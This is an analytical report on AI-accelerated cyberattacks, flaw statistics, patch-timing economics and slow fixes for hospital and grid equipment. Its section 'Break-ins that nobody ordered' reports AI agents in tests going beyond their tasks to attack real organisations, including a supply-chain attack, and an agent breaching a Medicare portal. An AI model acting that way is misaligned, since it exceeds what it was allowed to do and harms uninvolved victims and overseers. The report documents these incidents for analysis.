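Other investigators have found similar operations. In August the Israeli firm Gambit Security reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the AI coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. In September it described a spree, also run with agents, that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 credit card records. The security firm TrendAI analysed three more campaigns, which The Hacker News covers in *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In October an attacker's agent spent two days trying to break into OpenCode, a coding platform. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the attacker got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, up to $1,700 in some cases.

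Forlini also quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks autonomous attacks are becoming more common because models have become better at coding and using other software. That explanation fits the cases, but a series of cases isn't enough to establish how often these attacks happen. Part of the increase may be due to investigators having started to look for AI agents.

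### Break-ins that nobody ordered

AI agents have also attacked real organisations with no human attacker involved. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces them to agents in a routine cyber test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to see what a criminal could do with them. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or services they rely on.

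AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the incident as one of several in the sector. It is not clear that stronger models are less prone to such behaviour. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models had.

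In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

These incidents are few and the known harm is small, but they weaken the common assumption in security planning that an organisation can judge its danger by asking who would want to attack it. An agent that breaks into a system as a means to an unrelated end may have no motive the victim could have foreseen. The three months of silence in the Australian case also matter, because an institution can't contain an intrusion it doesn't know about.

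### Whether attacks overall have changed

The best statistical evidence on the sceptical side is Garrity's analysis of VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026. Garrity combined flaws disclosed by Anthropic with records from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks flaws found with AI, for a total of 1,061. By mid-year VulnCheck had evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as its 1.4% rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that AI's impact has been "real but modest" and that people have overhyped its abilities relative to the evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* contrasts this finding with warnings of a "vulnpocalypse", a flood of new flaws that attackers exploit in bulk.

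The finding is evidence against the simplest version of that warning, which is that every flaw AI finds is a ready-made weapon. If that were true, far more than 14 should have turned up in attacks. But 14 is a small count, and the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.4% includes attacks on many old flaws, while the 1.3% covers one group of flaws, many of them recent. A fairer comparison would use the share of all flaws published in the first half of 2026 that attackers had exploited by the end of June. VulnCheck's counts put that share between 0.5% and 1%. If most of the AI-found flaws were equally new, attackers exploited them somewhat more often than other flaws of the same age. That could be because researchers with AI tools tend to examine widely used software, which attackers also prefer. The difference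 could also be due to chance, since there were only 14 cases.

Most exploited flaws first come under attack more than a month after publication, so an AI-found flaw published in June still faced most of its risk of attack when the count ended. The figure of 14 is therefore a minimum. The same delay affects ordinary flaws, so it doesn't by itself show that AI-found flaws are worse.

A more basic difficulty is that the count is based on who found each flaw, not who attacked with it. The people who report flaws to software makers are mostly defenders. If a criminal's AI agent exploits an old flaw that a human discovered, the case adds nothing to the 14, and if the agent finds a new flaw, nobody may ever learn that AI was involved. Fagerland's hacker could have breached another thousand sites without changing Garrity's percentage. The figure is good evidence that flaws are not more dangerous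 merely because AI found them, but poor evidence about how much AI helps attackers.

Access to the models also matters. In the first half of 2026, few people could use Mythos Preview, then the strongest cyber model, and open-weight models were months behind. Garrity expects it to become clear over time whether exploitation rises as such models spread. They have been spreading since then. The large criminal campaigns in the news date from August onwards, and the first open-weight model to match June's closed models was released in November.

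Newer figures partly support both sides. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so there is still no sign that the typical flaw has become more dangerous. But if that share held for the whole period, attackers exploited about 1,400 flaws in ten and a half months, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck recorded in all of 2025. Institutions would then have more urgent patches to install each month, even if attackers took no less time to exploit each flaw.

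## Why do organisations take weeks or months to apply patches?

The US telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of security breaches, and the 2026 edition covers how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalogue during 2025. Organisations have the most reason to fix these flaws because attackers already use them. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) reports that these organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, down from 38% in 2024, and that the median time from detection to full patching rose from 32 days to 43.

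The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Organisations fixed 38% of such flaws in the earlier year and 26% in 2025, so a typical organisation seems to have fixed about four in each year. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an overall percentage, but it suggests that the number of flaws to patch grew by almost half while the number fixed stayed level.

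Over the same period, the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31%. The data predate the latest AI models, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Organisations were therefore losing ground before the surge in AI-found flaws in 2026.

### Nine, 43 or 87 days

Other estimates of the median time to patch range from nine to 87 days, mostly because they measure different things. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) draws on some of the data behind Verizon's study and puts the median at nine days, the same as a year earlier. Moody's *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026) puts it at 87 days for about 9,500 companies and public bodies, most of which have Moody's credit ratings. All three medians concern flaws in CISA's catalogue.

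| Source | What it counts | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | One flaw on one machine, if someone eventually fixed it | Detection by a scan | Fix on that machine | 9 days |
| Verizon | One flaw in one organisation | Detection | Full patching | 43 days |
| Moody's | One flaw on an internet-facing system | First sighting from outside | Flaw no longer visible | 87 days |

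Suppose a scan finds a flaw on ten of a hospital's computers, and staff fix them after 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 9, 12, 20, 30 and 43 days. The median time to fix is nine days, but an attacker who needs only one vulnerable computer can exploit the flaw until day 43.

Two features of Qualys's method lower its median further. It gives each machine equal weight, so a company that updates 100,000 laptops automatically counts for far more than a clinic with 50 computers. It also leaves out machines that nobody fixed. When Qualys includes them, half the machines are fixed by some point between one and four weeks after CISA lists the flaw.

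Moody's relies on internet scans by its affiliate Bitsight, which can detect about 35% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue. The scans cover systems that face the internet, such as web servers and remote-access gateways, but not the office computers behind them. A flaw counts as closed once scans have failed to find it for 15 days. The median time to close a flaw was 59 days for those that ransomware gangs had used and 107 days for those outside the catalogue, so organisations seem to prioritise the most dangerous ones.

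*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes the 87 days as running from disclosure. But Moody's counts from Bitsight's first detection, which often comes days or weeks later, so the delay from disclosure would be longer. Verizon's 43-day figure also understates the delay from disclosure when an organisation's scanner is slow to recognise a new flaw.

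### The machines that nobody fixes

Medians don't show how long the slowest fixes take, so Qualys also presents its data as a survival curve, which tracks the share of instances still unfixed as the weeks pass. An instance is one flaw on one machine. For the percentages below, the weeks are counted from the day CISA added the flaw to its catalogue.

| Year to October | Instances (millions) | Open after 7 days | After 28 days | After 91 days | After 364 days |
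|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 120.8 | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 295.8 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527.3 | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

Organisations did worse in 2025 than in 2024 at every point, but only about as badly as in 2023. One bad year after two years of improvement isn't a long decline. (The 2022 figures are a poor baseline because CISA had only just opened its catalogue.)

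The growth in instances, nearly eightfold in four years, also overstates how much more work each organisation had. Qualys attributes part of the growth to wider coverage of its customers' systems. Between 2024 and 2025, instances in Qualys's data rose by 78%, while the median organisation in Verizon's data faced 45% more flaws. The difference presumably comes from flaws that affect more machines and from customers scanning more of what they own.

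The 9% still open after a year amounts to about 47 million instances. Few were being fixed by then, and the open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364. Qualys attributes this partly to forgotten servers, remote laptops, old systems, machines with no clear owner and systems too important to interrupt. Spring4Shell was a flaw in a component that programmers build into other software, so staff first had to find out which of their programs contained it. Fixes took 266 days on average, more than five times the median. Network equipment can also be very slow to patch. For a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, the operating system of many routers and switches, the median time to a fix was 232 days.

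The security firm Tenable, which also contributed to Verizon's study, found a similar pattern in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). In nearly every product category, more than half of the affected machines were unfixed. Tools for software developers did worst, followed by virtualisation software, which lets one physical machine run many servers. Restarting that machine interrupts every server on it, so administrators have good reason to delay patching it.

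These slow cases probably matter more than the median. Moody's found no clear relationship between a sector's average patching speed and how often its members suffered breaches. But sectors in which more organisations had a known exploited flaw older than 45 days suffered more breaches over the next two years. Size could explain some of this, because an organisation with more internet-facing systems is more likely to have an old flaw in one of them and also gives attackers more targets. In a typical month of 2025, 78% of the organisations with the largest internet presence had such a flaw, compared with 7.2% of those with the smallest.

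Qualys also compared when organisations finished patching 52 prominent flaws with when attackers first exploited them. Attackers had exploited 29 of the flaws by the day of disclosure, so no organisation could have patched those before the first attack. The average organisation finished patching only about six of the other 23 before the first known attack. Faster patching could have prevented attackers from being first on the remaining 17 or so. The sample favours flaws that attracted a lot of research, and the first attack anywhere may come long before the first attack on a given hospital.

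### How a backlog grows

An organisation's backlog of unfixed flaws changes each week by the number that arrive minus the number that staff fix. If $B_t$ is the backlog at the start of week $t$, $A_t$ the arrivals and $F_t$ the fixes, then

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + A_t - F_t$$

Suppose that a team can fix 100 instances of security flaws a week, and 100 arrive. The backlog stays constant. If arrivals rise to 120 and the team still fixes 100, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year. A team that always fixes the oldest instance first would then take more than ten weeks to reach a new one. If the organisation hired enough people to fix 130 a week while 120 kept arriving, they would need two years to clear the backlog.

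A team that instead fixes the newest flaws first handles 100 of each week's 120 as quickly as before and never gets to the other 20. The median time for the flaws it fixes stays the same, but the share never fixed rises from zero to 17%. Real teams choose more by urgency and convenience than by age, but the effect is similar. It would explain how Qualys's median could stay at nine days while the share of flaws still open after a year rose from 5.1% to 9.0%.

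In Qualys's data, organisations closed 68% more vulnerability instances in the year to October 2025 than in the year before, but 78% more arrived. The share closed by the end of the year fell from 96.4% to 91.1%, and the number left open rose from 10.7 million to 47.1 million.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), by the head of Qualys's research unit, concludes that people working through tickets by hand have reached something like a physical limit. It takes up Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching. The main evidence is that about 60% of vulnerability instances were still open a week after detection in all four years. But Qualys sells software that automates patching, so it benefits if customers believe that more staff or better management can't help.

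Other evidence counts against a fixed limit. In the latest year, organisations fixed 12% of instances before CISA listed the flaw, and the NHS patched nearly all its infected doctors' practices within days of WannaCry. The constant 60% seems more likely to result from ordinary routines, such as monthly maintenance windows and approval meetings, which managers can change or suspend. But suspending them for every patch would be expensive and carry its own risks.

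### The surge of 2026

The number of new vulnerabilities has since risen much faster. According to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), new CVEs rose from roughly 40,000 in 2024 to a record 48,185 in 2025. There were nearly 50% more in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast about 66,000 for the year, but the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

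Software makers are issuing more fixes to match. Poireault reports that Microsoft broke its record for security updates in three monthly releases in a row. In October it fixed more than 1,400 flaws. The security journalist Brian Krebs notes that this is more than it fixed in any earlier full year.

The NCSC had warned of this in Ollie Whitehouse's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). It argues that both software makers and users have built up "technical debt", a backlog of problems left alone because quick results mattered more. AI lets skilled people find and exploit these problems in bulk. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, Whitehouse expects a "forced correction" across all types of software, with a rush of updates for every organisation to install.

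The number of flaws is a poor measure of the resulting work. Installing one monthly Windows update can fix hundreds of them. Part of the growth in recorded flaws comes from better record-keeping. Atkinson, security chief of the non-profit Center for Internet Security, notes in the essay *Security Stagflation* that VulnCheck has been assigning CVEs to many older flaws that never had them. FIRST's analysts counted only flaws that attackers had exploited or that had more than a 10% estimated chance of exploitation. About 7% of the 2026 flaws met that test, and the number needing action had stayed nearly flat.

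FIRST's reassuring result dates from June, and the number of urgent flaws has probably grown along with the total since then. Atkinson accepts that most new flaws don't matter to most organisations, but replies that somebody still has to work out which ones do, and that the capacity to do this is now the scarce resource.

Organisations used to get much of that sorting free from the US government. Its standards agency, NIST, runs the National Vulnerability Database and aimed to add details such as severity scores and affected products to every CVE. Security teams and their scanning software use these details to work out which of their machines a flaw affects. According to Atkinson, NIST's analysts completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind.

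Since 15 April 2026 NIST has given priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue, in software the federal government uses and in software classed as critical. It still lists other flaws but doesn't schedule them for analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, on the growth in CVEs: "our ability to keep up is just not there". A large bank can pay a commercial supplier for the missing analysis, but a small clinic that runs an unusual program may have to read the software maker's notices itself or go without.

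### When it pays to wait

Some delay is deliberate, because a patch can crash a working program, clash with local settings or fail to remove the flaw. Organisations that install it first will find many of its faults. Waiting makes the patch safer to install but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Let $p_{\text{fail}}(t)$ be the chance that a patch still has an undiscovered fault $t$ days after its release, $p_{\text{breach}}(t)$ the chance that an unpatched system has suffered a break-in by then, and $C$ the cost of a break-in relative to that of a faulty patch. If installing the patch itself costs almost nothing, they recommend patching on the first day when

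$$p_{\text{fail}}(t) \le C \times p_{\text{breach}}(t)$$

To estimate the risk that a patch would be faulty, the researchers examined 136 security flaws from 1999 to 2001. Software makers had released patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the faults were found within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. Discoveries slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers suggested patching at one of those two points. They had no good general figure for the risk of a break-in, which varies widely between organisations. On this view, an administrator who patches late may be making "a rational choice".

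Their rule finds the day when the two expected costs are equal, which isn't always the day when their sum is lowest. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a new patch has a 5% chance of a hidden fault, which halves every five days as other users try it, and that a break-in costs five times as much as a faulty patch. With a daily break-in risk of $r$, and the cost of a faulty patch as the unit, the total expected cost of patching on day $t$ is

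$$K(t) = 0.05 \times 2^{-t/5} + 5rt$$

It pays to wait as long as another day reduces the expected cost of a fault by more than it adds to the expected cost of a break-in. Setting the derivative of $K$ to zero gives the best day,

$$t^* = 5 \log_2 \left( \frac{0.05 \ln 2}{25r} \right)$$

At a daily break-in risk of 0.02%, the best delay is about 14 days, whereas Beattie and colleagues' rule would give 11. At 0.1%, the best delay is about 2.4 days, and their rule would give 5. Above roughly 0.14%, the organisation should patch at once. The table shows the expected cost of several delays as a percentage of the cost of one faulty patch.

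| Delay after the patch's release | Break-in risk 0.02% a day | Break-in risk 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2.4 days | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 14 days | 2.1% | 7.7% |
| 43 days | 4.3% | 21.5% |

At the lower risk, even a 43-day delay costs slightly less than patching immediately, so an organisation that attackers rarely target can reasonably be slow. If the risk then rises fivefold, the same delay costs about four times as much as patching immediately. An organisation that kept patching after 14 days would see its expected cost more than triple.

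In this example, doubling the break-in risk shortens the best delay by five days, and doubling the fault risk lengthens it by five. AI could raise both risks. It makes attacks easier, and a software maker that rushes out hundreds of fixes may test each one less. A single deadline for all patches is therefore hard to justify. A three-day limit, like the one the US government uses for some flaws in its own agencies, would suit a daily risk of about 0.09% in this example. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built a model for large organisations that treats patch timing separately for network equipment and staff computers.

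Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice to wait would work much less well if everyone followed it, because fewer people would be left to discover faults in patches. An organisation can avoid relying on others by first installing each patch on a few of its own machines or on a test copy of the system, but the slowest organisations tend to lack the staff and equipment to do this.

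### Updates that caused outages

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The update contained new rules for detecting attacks rather than a patch for a vulnerability, so the incident is evidence of the danger of fast automatic updates in general but doesn't measure how often patches fail.

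CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so any customer that had waited two hours would have escaped. But customers could delay only new versions of CrowdStrike's main program, not files of detection rules like this one. The incident is a good argument for updating a few machines first and the rest some hours later. It gives much less support to waiting for weeks, because a fault that crashes every computer becomes obvious almost immediately. Subtler faults, such as one that slowly corrupts files, justify a longer wait.

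More recently, outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Nobody gave that explanation for the others. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The National Security Agency's outage is therefore the only confirmed case from that week of hurried patching taking down an important system, and the agency has far more security expertise than a typical hospital.

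### Equifax

Not every delay is a deliberate trade-off. In 2017 the American credit bureau Equifax decided to install an urgent patch within 48 hours but failed to do so. The Apache Software Foundation had released the patch on 7 March to fix a flaw in Struts, free software for building websites. The US government issued a warning the next day. On 9 March Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 employees, telling anyone responsible for a system running Struts to apply the patch.

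One such system was a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit records. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that the mailing list was out of date, so the warning didn't reach the people who should have installed the patch there. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that a developer who knew the company used Struts was not on the list. The developer's manager was, but didn't pass the message on. Equifax scanned its systems about a week later but missed the flaw.

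Attackers began their main intrusion into Equifax on 13 May, 67 days after the patch came out. An organisation that took 43 days to patch would have finished more than three weeks before that, although intruders had probed the website as early as 10 March. The attackers stayed for 76 days and took the personal data of about 148 million people. Equifax had let a security certificate expire, which stopped a device from inspecting the website's encrypted traffic. Staff noticed the intruders soon after renewing the certificate.

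Investigators found that Equifax's patching problems went well beyond one person, although its former chief executive, Richard Smith, told Congress that one employee had failed to pass on the instruction to patch. An internal audit in 2015 had counted more than 8,500 overdue fixes and reported that the company had no complete inventory of its systems. It also said patching ran on an "honor system", meaning that nobody checked whether staff had done it. Equifax still hadn't fixed this when it was attacked.

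In a 2018 report, House oversight committee staff also criticised how Equifax divided responsibility. The security team reported to the chief legal officer, while the people who ran the computers and installed the patches reported to the chief information officer. The security team could announce a 48-hour deadline but had no reliable way to ensure the other department met it.

The company had no inventory of its systems, so nobody could say which ones needed the patch, and it relied on an email reaching the right person. Faster scanning or more staff would have helped only if someone had also known that the dispute website used Struts and been responsible for updating it.

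Equifax also had weak incentives to patch quickly. The stolen records described consumers, most of whom had never chosen to deal with Equifax and couldn't take their business elsewhere. Murphy and Stone observe that companies are rarely liable for the losses a breach causes to other people. In the invented example above, if a break-in costs outsiders as much as it costs the organisation, the best delay for everyone together is five days shorter than the one the organisation would choose for itself. Equifax did pay for some of the harm to others, agreeing in 2019 to settle with US authorities for at least $575 million.

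## Why do fixes reach hospitals and utilities later?

The delays measured so far mostly concern fixes that an organisation could already install. Hospitals and utilities often have to wait first for the manufacturer of their equipment to make a fix. An X-ray workstation or a substation controller contains software from many sources, including libraries, which are ready-made code that programmers build into their own products. When someone corrects a mistake in a library, the machines that contain it stay vulnerable until the correction has passed through several other organisations.

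### From a corrected line of code to a protected machine

The library's maintainers correct its code. If the library is open source, anyone can read its code, and the correction usually becomes public at once. The maintainers later publish a numbered release that others can test and refer to. The company that makes the workstation builds this release into its own software, checks that the product still works safely and ships an update. The hospital then tests the update and installs it when it can spare the machine.

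| Step | Who controls it | What the hospital or utility can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the library's code | Library maintainers | Very little, since it rarely knows |
| Publish a numbered release | Library maintainers | Limit access to the equipment, if someone has issued a warning |
| Build the release into the product | Product maker | Ask whether the product is affected and when an update will come |
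| Test for safety, or for conformance with a technical standard | Product maker, sometimes with an outside laboratory | Prepare its own tests |
| Wait for a maintenance window | Hospital or utility | Bring the window forward, if it can do without the equipment |
| Install the update | Hospital, utility or the maker's technician | Arrange a site visit if the work needs one |

A hospital usually can't bypass the manufacturer and fix a device itself. It doesn't have the source code, and many devices accept only software with the manufacturer's digital signature. Even with the code and good programmers, it would have no evidence that a scanner it had altered still delivered the right dose of radiation.

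### DCMTK and libIEC61850

Two cases from 2026 show how long the early steps can take. In *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, Abhinav Agarwal, a software engineer at the data-security company Rubrik, describes using AI to look for flaws in two software libraries, one for medical imaging and one for the power grid. Each search took less than a week.

The imaging library, DCMTK, handles DICOM, the standard format hospitals use to store and exchange medical images. It contained five flaws, one of which let a person without a password see who was scheduled for a scan and when. According to the timeline in *OFFIS DCMTK* (Agarwal, 2026), the maintainers received the report on 11 May, published their first fix on 12 May and published the rest on 29 May. CISA issued its advisory on 30 June, seven weeks after the first fix and 32 days after the last ones.

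The advisory didn't give hospitals or manufacturers a numbered release to adopt. CISA's CVE Program entry for the most serious flaw, *OFFIS DCMTK Toolkit Path Traversal* (2026), refers users to a snapshot, a copy of the code in development. A snapshot changes as developers keep working, so a manufacturer that tests this week's copy can't assume the results hold for next week's. The DCMTK project's page lists the next release, 3.7.1, as 90% complete, with 20 of 22 planned changes done. No numbered release with the fixes had appeared when Agarwal wrote about both cases, sometime after 23 July.

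Sources also disagreed about which versions were affected. The HIPAA Journal's *Security Researcher Identifies Quintet of Bugs in Toolkit Used in DICOM* (2026) lists versions before 3.7.0, while CISA's entry includes 3.7.0 itself. A hospital using 3.7.0 could have read the article and wrongly thought it was safe. Many hospitals couldn't have checked their version at all, because they don't know which of their imaging products contain DCMTK. Agarwal suggested that they ask each supplier whether it uses the library, which version it uses, and when it will ship a corrected product.

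Some users could get fixes sooner through Debian, a free operating system that distributes its own package of DCMTK. Debian's *Information on source package dcmtk* lists at least one of the five flaws as fixed in some Debian releases, though its maintainers postponed the fix in another. This helps a hospital that runs Debian's package, but not one whose scanner contains the manufacturer's own copy of the library.

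The power-grid library, libIEC61850, carries messages inside electrical substations. According to the industrial security firm Claroty, substation devices use one protocol, MMS, to exchange readings and settings with the control software and another, GOOSE, to exchange information with each other. Agarwal found four flaws in how the library handles these messages. The maintainer received the report on 7 May and had corrected all four in the public code by the next day (Agarwal 2026, *libIEC61850*). The numbered release and CISA's advisory came out on 23 July, 76 days later.

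On 23 July, Agarwal also published code that demonstrates the flaws, after telling CISA and the vendor about the plan on 3 July. A product maker that first learned of the flaws from the advisory therefore started work on its update when anyone could already download the code.

The danger was probably smaller than these dates suggest. CISA notes in the CVE Program's *Stack-based Buffer Overflow in MZ Automation libIEC61850* (2026) that Agarwal could run commands on the target only with a standard memory protection switched off. With that protection on, an attacker might corrupt the program's memory or crash the program, which is still serious in a substation. When CISA last updated the two entries, in July, it knew of no exploitation of the worst flaw in either library.

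Two cases chosen by the person who found the flaws can't show what is typical. For a baseline, *Open or Sneaky?* (Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams, 2021) analysed 4,377 security advisories for open-source packages in seven programming ecosystems.

| Interval | Typical package (median) | DCMTK | libIEC61850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From public fix to numbered release | Under 4 days | No release by the advisory, 49 days after the first fix | 76 days |
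| From release to advisory | 25 days | Advisory came first | Same day |

Medians of separate intervals don't strictly add up, but a typical package seems to go about a month between a public fix and a warning. DCMTK's seven weeks and libIEC61850's eleven are longer than that without being extraordinary. The wait for a numbered release was far longer than usual, and that is the step the rest of the chain depends on. (Imtiaz and colleagues studied packages for languages such as Java and Python, so their figures may not be the right standard for industrial libraries.)

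In both cases, AI shortened the work before the fix. It found the flaws quickly, and Agarwal's reports gave the exact lines at fault, so the maintainers could confirm the flaws and start fixing them within a day. Careless use of AI lengthens that work. According to Agarwal, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in January 2026 after AI-written junk reports cut the share of genuine ones from above 15% to below 5%.

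### How the steps add up

Let $R$ be the time from a public fix to a library release, $B$ the time the product maker needs to build and test its update, and $S$ the time the buyer spends testing it. If maintenance windows come every $P$ days and the update becomes ready at a random moment, it waits $P/2$ days on average. The expected delay from public fix to installation is then

$$T = R + B + S + \frac{P}{2}$$

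The maintainers of libIEC61850 took 76 days to publish a release with the fix. If the product maker then needed 60 days, the utility needed 14, and maintenance windows came every 182 days, for an average wait of 91, the total would be 76 + 60 + 14 + 91 = 241 days. The utility's own records would show only the last 105, because they start when the product update arrives. If the maintainers had published the release within the usual four days, the total would have been 169.

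Fixed windows can also turn a short delay into a long one. An update that misses a window by a day waits another six months, while finishing an update ten days earlier may not change the date it is installed. Finding the flaw faster starts the process sooner but doesn't reduce $T$. If AI finds more flaws, manufacturers and their customers have more updates to take through the same steps.

### A public fix without a warning

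A fix shows a skilled reader where the mistake was. An attacker can compare the code before and after the fix, work out what kind of input the old version mishandled, and try it on systems that still run that version. Defenders could read the same code, but a hospital has no reason to study every change to every library in its equipment.

Agarwal gives the example of Ivanti, a software company that shipped what looked like a routine update in February 2025. Mandiant judged that a group linked to China had probably studied the update. The group was breaking into customers' systems by mid-March, weeks before Ivanti issued an advisory. Ivanti's customers could have installed the update but didn't know it was urgent, whereas a hospital waiting for a manufacturer's DCMTK update had nothing to install.

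AI makes this kind of reading easier. Nozomi Networks' *Zero-Days at AI Speed* cites a test in which a restricted model produced working exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows within hours. Nozomi sells protection for industrial networks, so it benefits when customers are alarmed. The testers also told the model which flaws to exploit, whereas an attacker who monitors a software library must first notice that one change among hundreds repairs a security flaw.

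Researchers have trained models to spot security fixes among code changes, mainly to help defenders. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) found that the models relied mostly on the short message a programmer writes to describe a change. Models trained on the messages alone did nearly as well as models that also saw the code. A bland message may therefore hide a fix from such tools, but relying on this would be risky against stronger models, which can analyse the code itself.

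Imtiaz and colleagues recommend that maintainers prepare security fixes in a private copy of the code and publish them only with the release. For libIEC61850, this would have eliminated the 76 days when the fixes were public but unexplained, although the flaws would have remained in substations just as long. When a fix has to be public before the release is ready, Agarwal proposes an interim advisory that names the affected component and versions.

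Early warnings can also help attackers. On 30 July 2026 CISA warned about flaws in lib60870, a library used in energy and water equipment and produced by the maker of libIEC61850. Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026) reports that the maker advised customers to update to version 2.4.1 "when it is available". Attackers can learn from such a warning about a flaw that nobody can yet patch. The warning is worthwhile if enough operators can isolate the equipment in the meantime and if attackers had a fair chance of noticing the public fix anyway. Both conditions may hold for a well-staffed power company, but a small clinic that can't act on the warning is only put at greater risk.

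### Old machines in hospitals

Hospitals keep equipment much longer than software makers support the programs inside it. The FBI warned in a September 2022 notice that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years. A scanner bought with Windows 7 in 2012 and kept for 15 years would run until 2027, but Microsoft's ordinary support for Windows 7 ended in January 2020. Once that support ends, the hospital depends on the manufacturer to arrange extended support or a new version, and it may have to buy a new scanner to get either.

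Published rates of vulnerable equipment range from 9% to 99%, largely because some are shares of devices and others are shares of hospitals. In a 2025 study of 351 healthcare organisations, Claroty found known exploited vulnerabilities on 9% of about 2.25 million connected medical devices, and 99% of the organisations had at least one such device. Organisations had about 6,400 devices on average, so a 9% rate means nearly 580 vulnerable devices at an average organisation.

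The FBI's notice gave a much higher rate per device, 53%, but it included other connected equipment in hospitals and counted critical flaws whether or not attackers had ever used them. ManageEngine's *HIPAA Security Rule updates* reports that 96% of hospitals have vulnerable legacy systems. That figure matches a 2023 analysis by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which relied on hospitals' own reports. One old computer is enough to put a hospital in the 96%, so the 9% is a better guide to how much equipment needs attention. Even at 9%, the average organisation has hundreds of devices to patch, isolate or replace.

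### What the law requires of manufacturers

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A manufacturer that applies to sell one must have a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the sale. It must also give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones. With this list, a manufacturer or hospital could check for DCMTK in minutes, provided the list is complete and the hospital has a copy.

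Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance* explains that how soon a manufacturer must patch a vulnerability depends on the risk it poses. Patches for flaws that pose a controlled risk may follow a regular cycle that the manufacturer can justify, while patches for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks must come as soon as possible. The law gives no number of days for either. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, however, a manufacturer can avoid filing a formal report if it fixes an uncontrolled risk within 60 days of learning of it and meets some other conditions.

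The current guidance, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), describes what manufacturers should submit to show they meet section 524B. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the guidance's recommendations are not binding, though the law is. Devices that reached the market before March 2023 are the larger problem. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the previous year's edition of the guidance did not address how legacy devices that can't be patched could comply. Devices last 10 to 30 years, so many of those legacy devices will still be in use in the 2030s.

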